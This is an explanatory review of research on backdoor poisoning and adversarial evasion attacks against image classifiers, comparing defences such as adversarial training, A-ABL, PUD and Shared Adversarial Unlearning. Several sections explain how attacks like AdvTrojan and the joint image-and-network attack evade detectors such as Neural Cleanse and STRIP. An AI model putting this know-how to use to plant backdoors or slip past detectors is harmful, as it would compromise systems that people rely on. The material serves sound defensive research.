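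### How researchers test backdoor defences

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported running time. The five most common test attacks dated from 2021 or earlier, and most relied on visible triggers and wrong labels.

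They then ran about 2,800 successful experiments on representative defences, using five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift, which is designed to select a clean subset of the training data, kept the attack success rate near zero while keeping clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences either failed to stop attacks or severely reduced clean accuracy. Neural Cleanse and two related detectors could find successful BadNets backdoors but missed those planted by Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

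Spectral signatures did much worse than in Tran and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate after the defence was 63.5% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 95.3% at 20%. Part of the explanation may be that the method assumes poisoned images are a minority of the target class, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Poisoning 1% of the dataset can therefore put as many poisoned images in the target class as genuine ones, and poisoning 20% can add 10,000. A person glancing through such a class would notice the wrong labels at once. But even at 0.5%, where the poisoned images would still be a minority, the attack succeeded 41.4% of the time.

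Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that better tuning would probably have improved some results. They also repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, with the same network design and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them, so a single run can make a defence look much better or worse than it is.

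## Why might two separate defences not be enough?

A defender who trains a classifier adversarially to resist evasion, then runs a backdoor detector such as Neural Cleanse on it, may still be vulnerable for three reasons. Attackers can choose whichever attack the defender has covered less well. One defence may weaken the other. An attacker may also combine the two attacks into one that gets past both defences.

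### The attacker's choice

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to misread stop signs and can use either attack. The figures below are invented attack success rates.

| Defences in place | Evasion attack | Backdoor attack | Attacker's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Against evasion only | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Against backdoors only | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Against both | 30% | 5% | 30% |

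An attacker who can choose between evasion and a backdoor will use whichever is more likely to succeed. A defence against evasion alone therefore achieves nothing, because the attacker plants a backdoor instead. With both defences in place, cutting backdoor success from 5% to 1% would also achieve nothing, because the attacker would already be using evasion.

This holds only if the attacker can use both attacks. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) describes a case where that is likely, in which a developer trains on data collected from the public and then deploys the classifier where outsiders can supply the images. A company that photographs and labels its own signs and trains on its own computers has mostly ruled out backdoors. Its defence against evasion alone brings the attacker down to 30%, the same as both defences would. Some risk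 of a backdoor remains, because someone may have tampered with a software library or a pretrained network that the company uses.

The attacker's choice also depends on effort. Suppose planting a backdoor takes as much effort as 70 successful attacks are worth. Over 100 attempts on a classifier defended only against evasion, the backdoor is worth 95 − 70 = 25 successes and evasion is worth 30, so the attacker prefers evasion. A trigger keeps working once it is in place, so over 1,000 attempts the backdoor is worth 950 − 70 = 880 successes, compared with 300 for evasion. The attacker also needs to know which attack the classifier is less protected against. An attacker who chose between the two at random would succeed 62.5% of the time on average.

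A defender who faces both attacks therefore needs protection against both, which could come from two separate tools. But the last row of the table is right only if each defence works as well alongside the other as it does alone.

### How adversarial training can help a backdoor

Weng and colleagues tested this assumption by training pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. Their triggers were small patterns in the bottom right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. The attack was clean-label and poisoned 5% of the training images, which on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or half the target class.

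| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On all three datasets, adversarial training made the network more resistant to evasion but easier to backdoor. Even weaker backdoor attacks succeeded more often. When Weng and colleagues poisoned only 1% of CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 15.2% of images after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. With a single-pixel trigger, the rates were 31.1% and 69.8%.

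They found the same pattern with interval bound propagation, a training method that calculates how far any change within the budget could move the network's scores. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it raised backdoor success from 81.8% to 100%, although the network classified only 50.8% of clean images correctly. One result on MNIST fits the pattern less well. A network that combined adversarial training with layers that filter noise out of its activations kept 90.6% accuracy under attack, but the trigger worked on only 20.8% of images, close to the 17.2% for the undefended network. Resistance to evasion therefore does not always make a backdoor much easier to plant.

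Weng and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of robust features, which an evasion attacker cannot erase within the budget. For example, a training image might show a speed-limit sign with a yellow square on it and have the correct label. In ordinary training, the digits alone may bring the loss down to 0.01, so the network gains almost nothing by learning the square. In adversarial training, PGD first weakens the evidence from the digits. If the score for the correct label drops to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69. Changing each value by 8 steps cannot hide the square, so the network can lower its loss considerably by relying on it.

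The evidence for this explanation was a set of saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction. On an ImageNet photograph with and without the trigger, the adversarially trained network relied more on features that people would recognise. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, one reviewer found the explanation too weak because it rested on a single example. According to the meta-review, which sums up the reviewers' judgement, "trade-off" was probably not the best description. It suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks use different features and so pick up triggers more readily when the trigger agrees with the label. This fits the main experiments better, since they all used clean-label triggers. When the labels are wrong, ordinary training often plants the backdoor almost perfectly, so adversarial training can do little to strengthen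 it.

Weng and colleagues also describe an apparent exception to their explanation. One of their triggers removes the blue from a small area, which they regard as a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. This may not be an exception, because the change is too large for PGD to undo. Changing a blue value from 120 to 0, for example, is 15 times the budget of 8.

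### When adversarial training keeps a backdoor out

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that adversarial training can help or hinder a backdoor, depending on the perturbations used in training. They first tested the usual kind of perturbation, which changes pixel values, on CIFAR-10 images with a small checkerboard trigger in a clean-label attack. The attack's success rate rose with the perturbation budget and was still 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Weng and colleagues had trained at 8/255, within the range where a larger budget helps the attacker.

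Gao and colleagues then tried spatial adversarial training, in which the perturbation moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Clean accuracy was 84.2%, and the checkerboard trigger worked on only 3.0% of images. They suggest that moving the pixels breaks up the small pattern, so the network cannot learn to depend on it. With random movements, clean accuracy was similar, but the trigger still worked on 45.0% of images.

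The results were reversed when the trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image. Training on changed pixel values at 4/255 cut the trigger's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial training left it at about 80%. Clean accuracy with the pixel-value training was 87.2%. Both methods stopped the WaNet attack, which uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger.

A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of perturbation in composite adversarial training. They tested it with seven triggers. On CIFAR-10, average backdoor success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no trigger exceeded 5.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, average success fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, but one trigger still worked on 22.9% of images and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. In the journal version of the paper, Gao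 and colleagues report that the method does not completely remove a BadNets backdoor at poisoning rates of 5% or 10%.

These results don't show that composite training also protects against evasion. The paper reports clean accuracy and backdoor success but not robust accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 figures above come from training with pixel changes of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Gao and colleagues designed a backdoor attack to get past adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. But this was not a demanding test, because the same attack succeeded at most 48.7% of the time on a network with ordinary training. They also ran it against training on pixel changes alone, not the composite method.

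Other studies also disagree about whether adversarial training stops backdoors. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training with PGD cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% or less, and robust accuracy hardly fell at the lower poisoning rates. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), adversarial training of three network designs on CIFAR-10 greatly improved accuracy under PGD but did not reduce the success of a backdoor attack called Grond. Grond's trigger is a special kind of adversarial perturbation, so adversarial training might have been expected to stop it.

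### Filtering the data first

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, based a defence on the difference between triggers. They ran small evasion attacks on the training images of backdoored networks. Most ordinary images changed class easily, and so did images with faint triggers. Images with a conspicuous sticker resisted the attacks because the network strongly associated the sticker with the target class, which means that such resistance can reveal a backdoor.

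Their method, A-ABL, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data, including any poisoned images.
2. Run an evasion attack with a budget of about 2/255 on every training image, and remove the images that resist it.
3. Train a new network adversarially at 8/255 on the remaining images.

Zhao and Wressnegger compared this with adversarial training alone. Six of their seven attacks on CIFAR-10 appear below. The original poisoning rate was 10%, except in the clean-label attack, where they put the sticker on half of the images in the target class.

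| Trigger | Poisoned share after filtering | Backdoor success, adversarial training alone | Backdoor success, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets sticker | 0.13% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Clean-label sticker | 0.00% | 99.97% | 0.6% |
| Stripes that vary by image | 0.32% | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 10.04% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Sample-specific noise | 10.49% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| WaNet | 11.52% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

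The filter removed nearly all the sticker images but did not stop the faint triggers. An ordinary network trained on the filtered data still assigned the target class to 99.95% of images with the Hello Kitty trigger. Adversarial training stopped the faint triggers but not the stickers. Using both reduced the average success rate across all seven attacks to 3.0%, compared with 59.2% for adversarial training alone.

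A-ABL protected against evasion about as well as adversarial training alone. Average accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 47.2% with A-ABL and 46.7% with adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 82.9% and 83.4% respectively. The main drawback is lost data, because the filter also removes ordinary images that resist the small attack. On a traffic-sign dataset with no poisoned images, it discarded about half the data, and clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 87.4%.

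A-ABL could still fail against a trigger that is fragile enough to pass the filter but strong enough to survive adversarial training. Grond's trigger is strong enough to survive adversarial training. Even so, the results show that a defender can avoid the conflict Weng and colleagues found, at least for these seven attacks, by choosing a data filter that catches what adversarial training misses.

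### Changing the image and the model together

An attacker who controls the victim's network can also coordinate the two attacks. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who wants one particular photograph x to get the target class t. The attacker can change the photograph, but people may notice. The attacker can also change the network, but this may cause errors on other photographs and give the tampering away. Pang and colleagues combined the two in one problem:

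minimise over δ and Θ: L(F(x + δ; Θ), t) + λ · [size of δ] + ν · [change in the network's answers on other images]

The constants λ and ν set how much the attacker cares about each risk. If Θ must stay fixed, the attack is an evasion attack. If δ must be zero, it is a poisoning attack on a single image. If many images must share the same δ and target class, it is a backdoor attack.

Pang and colleagues found what they call mutual reinforcement: a small change to the image greatly reduces how much the attacker needs to change the network, and vice versa. On traffic signs, they allowed a change to the image only 5% as large as evasion alone would need. This cut the harm to other images by more than 48%, compared with changing the network alone. But changing the network alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, so the reduction was only about 0.13 points. A similar percentage cut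 would matter more on their 20-class selection from ImageNet, where changing the network alone lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

Combining the two changes also raised the classifier's score for the wrong answer. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, Pang and colleagues limited each change to a fifth of its size in the corresponding single attack. Evasion alone gave the target class a score of about 0.25, and poisoning alone gave about 0.4. Together they gave more than 0.8. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because an attacker who can alter both the image and the network has more power.

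Geometry helps explain why the harm to other images falls so quickly. If x lies at distance h from the decision boundary, evasion moves x by h, whereas poisoning makes the boundary bulge by h to take in x and any other images inside the bulge. If the attacker moves x halfway, the bulge needs only half the height. Halving the height of a shallow bulge cuts its volume to about a quarter in three dimensions and about a forty-fifth in ten, and images have thousands of dimensions. The real reduction in harm is smaller than these figures suggest, partly because the calculation treats the boundary as part of a sphere and assumes that images fill the bulge evenly.

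The attacker can use this flexibility to avoid detectors. On CIFAR-10, with one balance of the two changes, two detectors that examine the image caught 29% and 43% of attacks, and a detector that examines the network's behaviour around the image caught 29%. On the ImageNet selection, Pang and colleagues gradually changed the image more and the network less. One image detector's catch rate rose from 17% to 53%, while the network detector's fell from 63% to 44%. An attacker who knows that the defender has only the image detector can therefore change the network more and the image less, and can do the reverse if the defender has only the network detector.

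Pang and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned networks by adversarial retraining. On the skin lesions, ordinary PGD then succeeded less than 40% of the time with a budget of 0.03, but the joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time with a budget of only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.001 is about a quarter of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The altered network was probably responsible for nearly all of the joint attack's success, and the retraining had failed to remove the planted error.

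### A backdoor that needs a perturbation

The AdvTrojan attack combines a trigger and a perturbation that are each harmless alone. In *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and colleagues trained networks that behave like adversarially trained ones until a trigger appears in the image. The trigger switches off the network's resistance to evasion, so a small perturbation can then change its classification.

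On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 89.3% of ordinary images and 39.8% of images perturbed by PGD with a budget of 8/255. When images had both the trigger and the perturbation, accuracy fell to 0.3%. The attacker doesn't need the victim's network to compute the perturbation. When Liu and colleagues computed it on a separately trained ordinary network, accuracy on images with both was 1.4%.

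They explain the switch by suggesting that the network relies on robust features when the trigger is absent and also uses non-robust ones when it is present. Non-robust features still work well on ordinary pictures, which would explain why the trigger alone leaves accuracy unchanged.

Liu and colleagues call the result "fake robustness". A buyer who tested the network with PGD would measure nearly the same accuracy as for an honestly trained robust network. Accuracy also falls gradually as the perturbation budget grows, as it should in a network that resists evasion without obfuscating its gradients, so the network would pass the usual checks for obfuscated gradients.

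Backdoor detectors did badly as well. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged no class, and STRIP missed every attack at a false rejection rate of 2%. Both look for a trigger that forces the network to give the target class, which AdvTrojan's trigger does not do. They did slightly better on MNIST, where Neural Cleanse missed 84% of attacks and STRIP missed 80%. Pang and colleagues had proposed combining the two detectors, but the combination missed every attack on all three datasets where Liu and colleagues tried it.

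Liu and colleagues also adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that leaves the answer unchanged but makes the network vulnerable to a perturbation. This is the right thing to look for, but the search failed, which they attribute to the much larger number of possibilities it has to cover. Because they designed the attack, they had less reason than a defender to keep improving the search.

The attack is hard to carry out. The attacker must poison 10% to 20% of the training data, and the poisoned images carry full sets of class scores instead of ordinary labels, which a trainer who expects one class name per image would probably notice. The attacker also has less control over which error occurs. Targeted attacks produced the chosen class between 52% and 87% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the class, and between 10% and 72% of the time on MNIST. On larger photographs from Caltech-101,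 the network correctly classified only 40.7% of ordinary images and 12.3% of perturbed ones, so it hardly appeared robust.

Liu and colleagues tested only defences that examine the finished network or the incoming image, not filters that search the training data. On CIFAR-10, such a filter would have between 5,000 and 10,000 poisoned images to find, all with the same white mark.

### The case for separate layers

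A defender could protect the data, the model and the incoming images separately against these attacks. Protecting the data matters most for the problems above. If nobody has tampered with the training data or the weights, adversarial training has no trigger to strengthen, and neither AdvTrojan nor the joint attack can work. The defender then only has to deal with evasion.

Two separate defences can also work well when applied one after the other. Weng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a complicated clean-label trigger, then used the reconstructed trigger to remove the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate fell from 92.7% to 1.2%. On an ordinary network with wrongly labelled poisoned images, the same procedure left the success rate at 39.3%. Because both the labelling and the training method differed, the comparison doesn't show how much adversarial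 training helped.

Two combinations failed in the same experiments. Weng and colleagues tested spectral signatures and activation clustering, which use a network's activations to look for poisoned images, on adversarially trained networks. At a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, about half of the images that each method removed were poisoned. Half of the target class was poisoned, so removing images from that class at random would have done as well. Here too the labels may be partly responsible, because clean-label poisoned images are harder to separate from ordinary ones. A defender who chose these filters for their results on ordinary networks would have got almost no benefit from them.

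Zhao and Wressnegger provide better evidence for separate layers. They added adversarial training to D-ST, an existing defence that was not designed to be combined with it. D-ST sorts training images into clean, suspicious and poisoned groups. On CIFAR-10, with D-ST alone, WaNet still worked on 99.7% of images and the Hello Kitty trigger on 55.5%. Adversarial training on the images that D-ST had sorted as clean or suspicious reduced these figures to 3.7% and 6.0%. Clean accuracy was 81.1% and 82.4%, roughly what adversarial training normally gives.

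Using several detectors can also make it harder for an attacker to shift the change between the image and the network. In Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, three detectors caught 29%, 43% and 29% of attacks. If their misses were independent, at least one detector would catch about 71% of attacks, though their false alarms would also add up. But the misses may well not be independent, since an attacker who knows about all three detectors can look for a balance that evades them all.

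Layered defences therefore need to be tested together, because a system can pass a separate test for each attack and still be unsafe. A classifier with the AdvTrojan backdoor passed both a PGD test and a Neural Cleanse test on CIFAR-10. A joint test would involve training the system on poisoned data with every layer in place, then showing it ordinary images, perturbed images, triggered images, and images with both changes. Gao, Wu and colleagues report results for ordinary and triggered images, and Zhao and Wressnegger also report results for perturbed images, but only images with both changes would expose AdvTrojan. Researchers can run this test because they planted the trigger, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't.

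Layering separate defences offers the least protection to people who download a trained model, because they have no training data to check. They can only inspect the model, screen its inputs or retrain it. The AdvTrojan attack evaded every model and input detector that Liu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, and adversarial retraining did not remove the errors that Pang and colleagues had planted.

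## Can one training procedure protect against both?

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, propose retraining a finished network, first to remove a backdoor and then to make it resist evasion. The method relies on a link between the two attacks, which they found by running ordinary evasion attacks on backdoored networks.

### Where evasion attacks on a backdoored network lead

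Niu and colleagues ran an untargeted evasion attack against a clean network using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes. When they attacked a network with a backdoor whose target was class 0, it classified more than 40% of the altered images as class 0, compared with the roughly 11% expected from an even spread over nine wrong classes. The attack used no information about the trigger or its target. The researchers saw the same skew with other target classes, with sticker, blended and warped triggers, and on traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. It also appeared under different limits on the perturbation and with both PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

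Niu and colleagues also compared the images' features, meaning the activations of the last convolutional layer. With a WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, the features of the backdoored network's adversarial examples were on average 0.90 away from those of the triggered images and 2.64 away from those of adversarial examples computed on a clean network. With a BadNets sticker, the distances were 0.97 and 2.09. Niu and colleagues suspect that a backdoor leaves behind neurons that push strongly towards the target class, and that an evasion attack tends to activate them because this is a quick way to change the network's answer.

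The distances are weaker evidence than the skew in the labels. This late in a network, images with the same predicted class tend to have similar features, whatever caused the prediction, so an adversarial example labelled "class 0" should lie fairly close to a triggered image with the same label. A more informative comparison would use only adversarial examples that reach class 0 in both networks. The skew doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor, since universal perturbations also pushed images into a few dominant classes on the clean GoogLeNet.

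Niu and colleagues back up the observation with a theorem about linear classifiers. Suppose an attacker adds the same pattern P to ℓ training images of one class. To fit them, training gives that class extra weight along P. A later evasion attack follows the weights, so part of its perturbation r should point along P. The theorem gives a minimum for that part, written r_P:

|r_P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1)A / √((√2 − 1)²A² + (A + B)²)

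Here A = ℓ|P|² and B = √2·K/(e^τ + K), where K is the number of classes and τ is the margin by which the classifier classifies clean images correctly. With 500 poisoned images, a trigger that turns one black pixel white, ten classes and a margin of 5, A is 1,500, B is 0.09 and the minimum is 0.38.

The guaranteed share never exceeds 0.383, however large A becomes, so the angle between the perturbation and the trigger can still be as large as 67.5 degrees. Niu and colleagues conclude that the two are "very similar", which is more than the theorem shows. Still, 0.38 is far above the value of about 0.02 that a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would typically give. The theorem also assumes a trigger that adds a fixed pattern, so it doesn't cover WaNet.

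### Using the link to repair a network

If adversarial examples resemble triggered images, a defender who hasn't found the trigger can retrain the network on adversarial examples instead. The defender alters a photograph of a stop sign until the backdoored network labels it "speed limit", the backdoor's target class, then retrains the network on the altered photograph with its true label. Repeating this for every other class trains the network to associate the neurons that the trigger activates with many labels, which breaks their link to the target class.

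This retraining looks like the adversarial training that strengthened backdoors in Weng and colleagues' experiments, but their training data contained many images that paired the trigger with the target class. A repair works only if the retraining data contains few or no such images.

*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first version of the method. With a set of clean images equal to 5% of the training data, the method cut the success of five backdoors on CIFAR-10 from about 99% or more to between 0.5% and 1.4%. Without clean images, it had to select its own from the poisoned training data, and the BadNets sticker still worked 11.3% of the time. Mu and colleagues explain that a few sticker images are enough to plant this backdoor, and the method had selected some of them as clean.

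They also chose the settings of the evasion attack separately for each backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the backdoor cannot do. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), Wei, Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce the method but did not get satisfactory results. The method's code was not yet public, and its paper left out the attack's settings, the learning rates and the share of data to filter.

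### How Progressive Unified Defense works

Niu and colleagues' Progressive Unified Defense (PUD) extends this method. It starts with a backdoored network and a small set of labelled images, some of which may be poisoned. In the main experiments, the set was a random tenth of the training data, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. A statistical filter called SPECTRE first removes images that look like outliers. The program then repeats five steps:

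1. Run an untargeted evasion attack on each remaining image and retrain the network on the altered images with their given labels.
2. Retrain it on the unaltered images, to recover the clean accuracy that the first step costs.
3. Average the new weights with those from earlier rounds. The averaged network is called the teacher, and the first step also penalises the network being trained, the student, for giving scores far from the teacher's.
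4. Use the teacher to look for poisoned images in the set, then run SPECTRE on what remains.
5. Raise the loss on the poisoned images it has found, so that the network unlearns the trigger, while a penalty keeps the weights from changing too much.

The final teacher is the repaired network. In the later rounds, each update averages 99.9% of the old teacher with 0.1% of the new student, so a single bad round can hardly change the teacher.

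The fourth step compares the raw scores of the original backdoored network with those of the teacher, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores. Suppose a stickered stop sign gets scores of 1, 8 and 0 for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning" from the original, and 7, 2 and 0 from the teacher. The cosine is 0.39. If an ordinary stop sign gets 9, 1 and 0 from the original and 7, 2 and 0 from the teacher, the cosine is 0.99. A low cosine therefore indicates that the original network's classification of the image depended on the backdoor.

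The two filters catch different images. In a set with 500 images poisoned with the BadNets sticker, score comparison alone found 455, SPECTRE found 488, and PUD found 499. With 5,000 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 4,259, or 85%, down from 98% in the smaller test, while PUD found 4,992. These counts don't include the clean images that the filters removed.

As the backdoor weakens, the model no longer tends to classify adversarial examples as the target class, and the first step becomes ordinary adversarial training. The same loop could therefore protect against evasion attacks too.

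### How well it removes backdoors

Niu and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger. In the table, the ImageNet subset has ten randomly chosen classes, and the percentages are attack success rates before and after the repair.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | ImageNet subset, before | ImageNet subset, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets sticker | 100% | 1.44% | 99.17% | 1.52% |
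| Blended picture | 100% | 0.55% | 97.90% | 0.65% |
| Faint stripes, clean-label | 98.96% | 0.31% | 99.91% | 0.42% |
| Pattern generated for each image | 99.24% | 0.53% | 88.53% | 0.73% |
| WaNet | 99.50% | 0.76% | 86.06% | 0.31% |

The repair lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 to 4.9 on the ImageNet subset. Neural Cleanse did slightly better against the sticker on CIFAR-10, cutting the attack's success rate to 0.83%. It failed against the last two triggers because it looks for one fixed pattern and they have none, whereas PUD does not need to reconstruct the trigger.

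### How well it resists evasion

Niu and colleagues then measured accuracy under PGD and compared PUD with normal training, adversarial training and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training designed to balance clean and robust accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.01% / 0.01% | 99.36% / 11.80% | 98.67% / 3.64% |
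| Adversarial | 89.46% / 77.49% | 92.16% / 70.77% | 94.31% / 79.18% |
| TRADES | 84.81% / 71.07% | 94.3% / 74.01% | 91.26% / 77.75% |
| PUD | 92.32% / 76.13% | 98.45% / 68.46% | 94.54% / 79.89% |

On the ImageNet subset, PUD's robust accuracy is 0.71 points higher than that of adversarial training. With only one figure for each method, this difference is too small to rank them. On the other two datasets, PUD has slightly lower robust accuracy but clearly higher clean accuracy.

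The main text of the paper names PGD as the attack but doesn't give its budget or number of steps, so readers can't compare these figures directly with other results. The test was probably much milder than the usual one, with a smaller budget, a different measure of perturbation size or a weaker attack. Standard adversarial training scored 77.49% on a version of ResNet-18, whereas the ResNet-18 that Amini and colleagues trained adversarially kept 49.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Even the leaderboard's record at that budget, set by a far larger network, is 75.28%.

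One experiment reports both kinds of protection for the same repaired CIFAR-10 network. Before the repair, the blended trigger worked on every image, and the network's robust accuracy was 0.24%.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues' method | 90.88% | 1.15% | 50.64% |
| With the averaged teacher | 90.36% | 0.84% | 56.74% |
| With SPECTRE | 92.36% | 1.02% | 61.13% |
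| With unlearning | 90.61% | 0.48% | 50.67% |
| PUD, with all three | 92.01% | 0.55% | 59.35% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that one procedure can protect against both attacks. Unlearning helps only against the backdoor. SPECTRE brings the largest gain against evasion, apparently because better filtering leaves more images for retraining. But PUD's robust accuracy here is 59.35%, almost 17 points lower than the 76.13% it reached on the same dataset in the comparison with adversarial training. The main text doesn't explain the gap, though a different backdoor or attack budget could account for it.

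Niu and colleagues tested triggered images and perturbed images separately, which would not expose a backdoor like AdvTrojan.

### Shared Adversarial Unlearning

Wei and colleagues use adversarial examples for a narrower purpose, to remove a backdoor. The defender has a backdoored network and a small clean dataset. Their method keeps an untouched copy of the original network and compares it with the network under repair. Suppose an evasion attack on a stop sign makes the network under repair answer "speed limit". There are three possibilities:

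| Type of adversarial example | Answer of the original network | Answer of the network under repair |
|---|---|---|
| Type I, shared | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| Type II | Stop sign | Speed limit |
| Type III | Warning sign | Speed limit |

The only adversarial examples that matter for the backdoor are shared ones, which the original and repaired networks misclassify in the same way. If a trigger made the original network misclassify an image as "speed limit" and still works after the repair, the triggered image is a shared example. Removing every shared example would therefore remove the backdoor, provided the trigger is a change that the evasion attack is allowed to make.

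Wei and colleagues turn this into a bound on what they call backdoor risk:

R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv

R_bd is the share of images outside the target class that the network still assigns to it when the trigger is added. R_adv is the share of those images that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. R_sub lies between the two. It counts only shared examples for images on which the trigger originally worked, and any adversarial example for the rest.

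Suppose the trigger fooled the original network on 98 of 100 stop signs. If an evasion attack can still fool the network under repair on 95 of the 100, R_adv limits the backdoor's success to 95%, which is hardly useful. If only 10 of the 98 signs have a shared example, and the attack can fool the network under repair on the two signs where the trigger failed, R_sub lowers the limit to 12%. In an actual run of adversarial training on TinyImageNet, adversarial risk exceeded backdoor risk by 96 percentage points.

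The defender doesn't know on which images the trigger worked, so the method looks for shared examples on all of them. For each batch of clean images, it runs five steps of PGD to find perturbations that fool both networks in the same way. It then adjusts the network under repair to keep classifying the clean images correctly and to lower this loss:

−ln(1 − p)

Here p is the score that the network under repair gives to the original network's wrong answer. The loss is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1. The bound holds for the worst perturbation allowed, but PGD only estimates that perturbation, so the finished network has no guarantee.

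On CIFAR-10, with clean images equal to 5% of the training data, Shared Adversarial Unlearning cut the average success rate of seven backdoors from 96.9% to 2.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.4%. It also did better than plain adversarial retraining, in which the model is retrained adversarially on clean images. On TinyImageNet, a blended trigger still worked on 38.0% of images after plain retraining, compared with 1.0% after Shared Adversarial Unlearning, and plain retraining's clean accuracy was five points lower. Mu and colleagues had reported 1.2% for plain retraining against a blended trigger on the same dataset, so the success of plain retraining seems to depend heavily on the settings.

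The loss lets the network assign a triggered image to a third class instead of the correct one. In a test on a VGG-19 network, the BadNets sticker produced the target class 0.08% of the time after the repair, but the network classified only 32.8% of the stickered images correctly. The attacker could no longer choose the network's answer but could still cause errors with the sticker.

### Triggers outside the search

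Shared Adversarial Unlearning failed against WaNet on TinyImageNet, where the trigger still worked on 85.8% of images. The evasion search could change each pixel value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. WaNet's largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.35 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.17 on CIFAR-10, where the repair worked. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the trigger's size, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ISSBA's largest change averaged 0.43 on TinyImageNet and its success rate still fell to 0.1%.

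A variant draws its perturbations at random from four sets, one of which moves pixels instead of changing their values. It cut WaNet's success rate on TinyImageNet to 0.15% but lowered clean accuracy from 54.7% to 51.1%. Using only the set that moves pixels also stopped WaNet, but the BadNets sticker still worked on 99.8% of images. As in composite adversarial training, no single kind of perturbation was enough.

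Wei and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoored network adversarially to make shared examples harder to find. The repair still reduced the average success rate of three backdoors from 96.5% to 2.4%. However, the attacker trained against perturbations of up to 8/255, while the defender searched up to 51/255, so the attacker had prepared for a much weaker search.

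None of these results measures protection against evasion. Wei and colleagues use "robust accuracy" to mean the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly. They note that adversarial risk stays high at their search limit, which is more than six times the usual budget.

### Other repairs that use evasion attacks

I-BAU, an earlier method, searches for a universal perturbation and trains the network to ignore it. This suits a fixed trigger better than one that changes with the image. Published results vary widely. Against a trigger generated for each image on CIFAR-10, Niu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 2.0% after I-BAU, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports 10.2%, and Wei and colleagues report 63.4%. A method's score in a rival's paper therefore depends a great deal on how the rival set it up. Against another backdoor, Trojan, *Prototype Guided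 Backdoor Defense* found that I-BAU cut clean accuracy from 93.0% to 63.9%.

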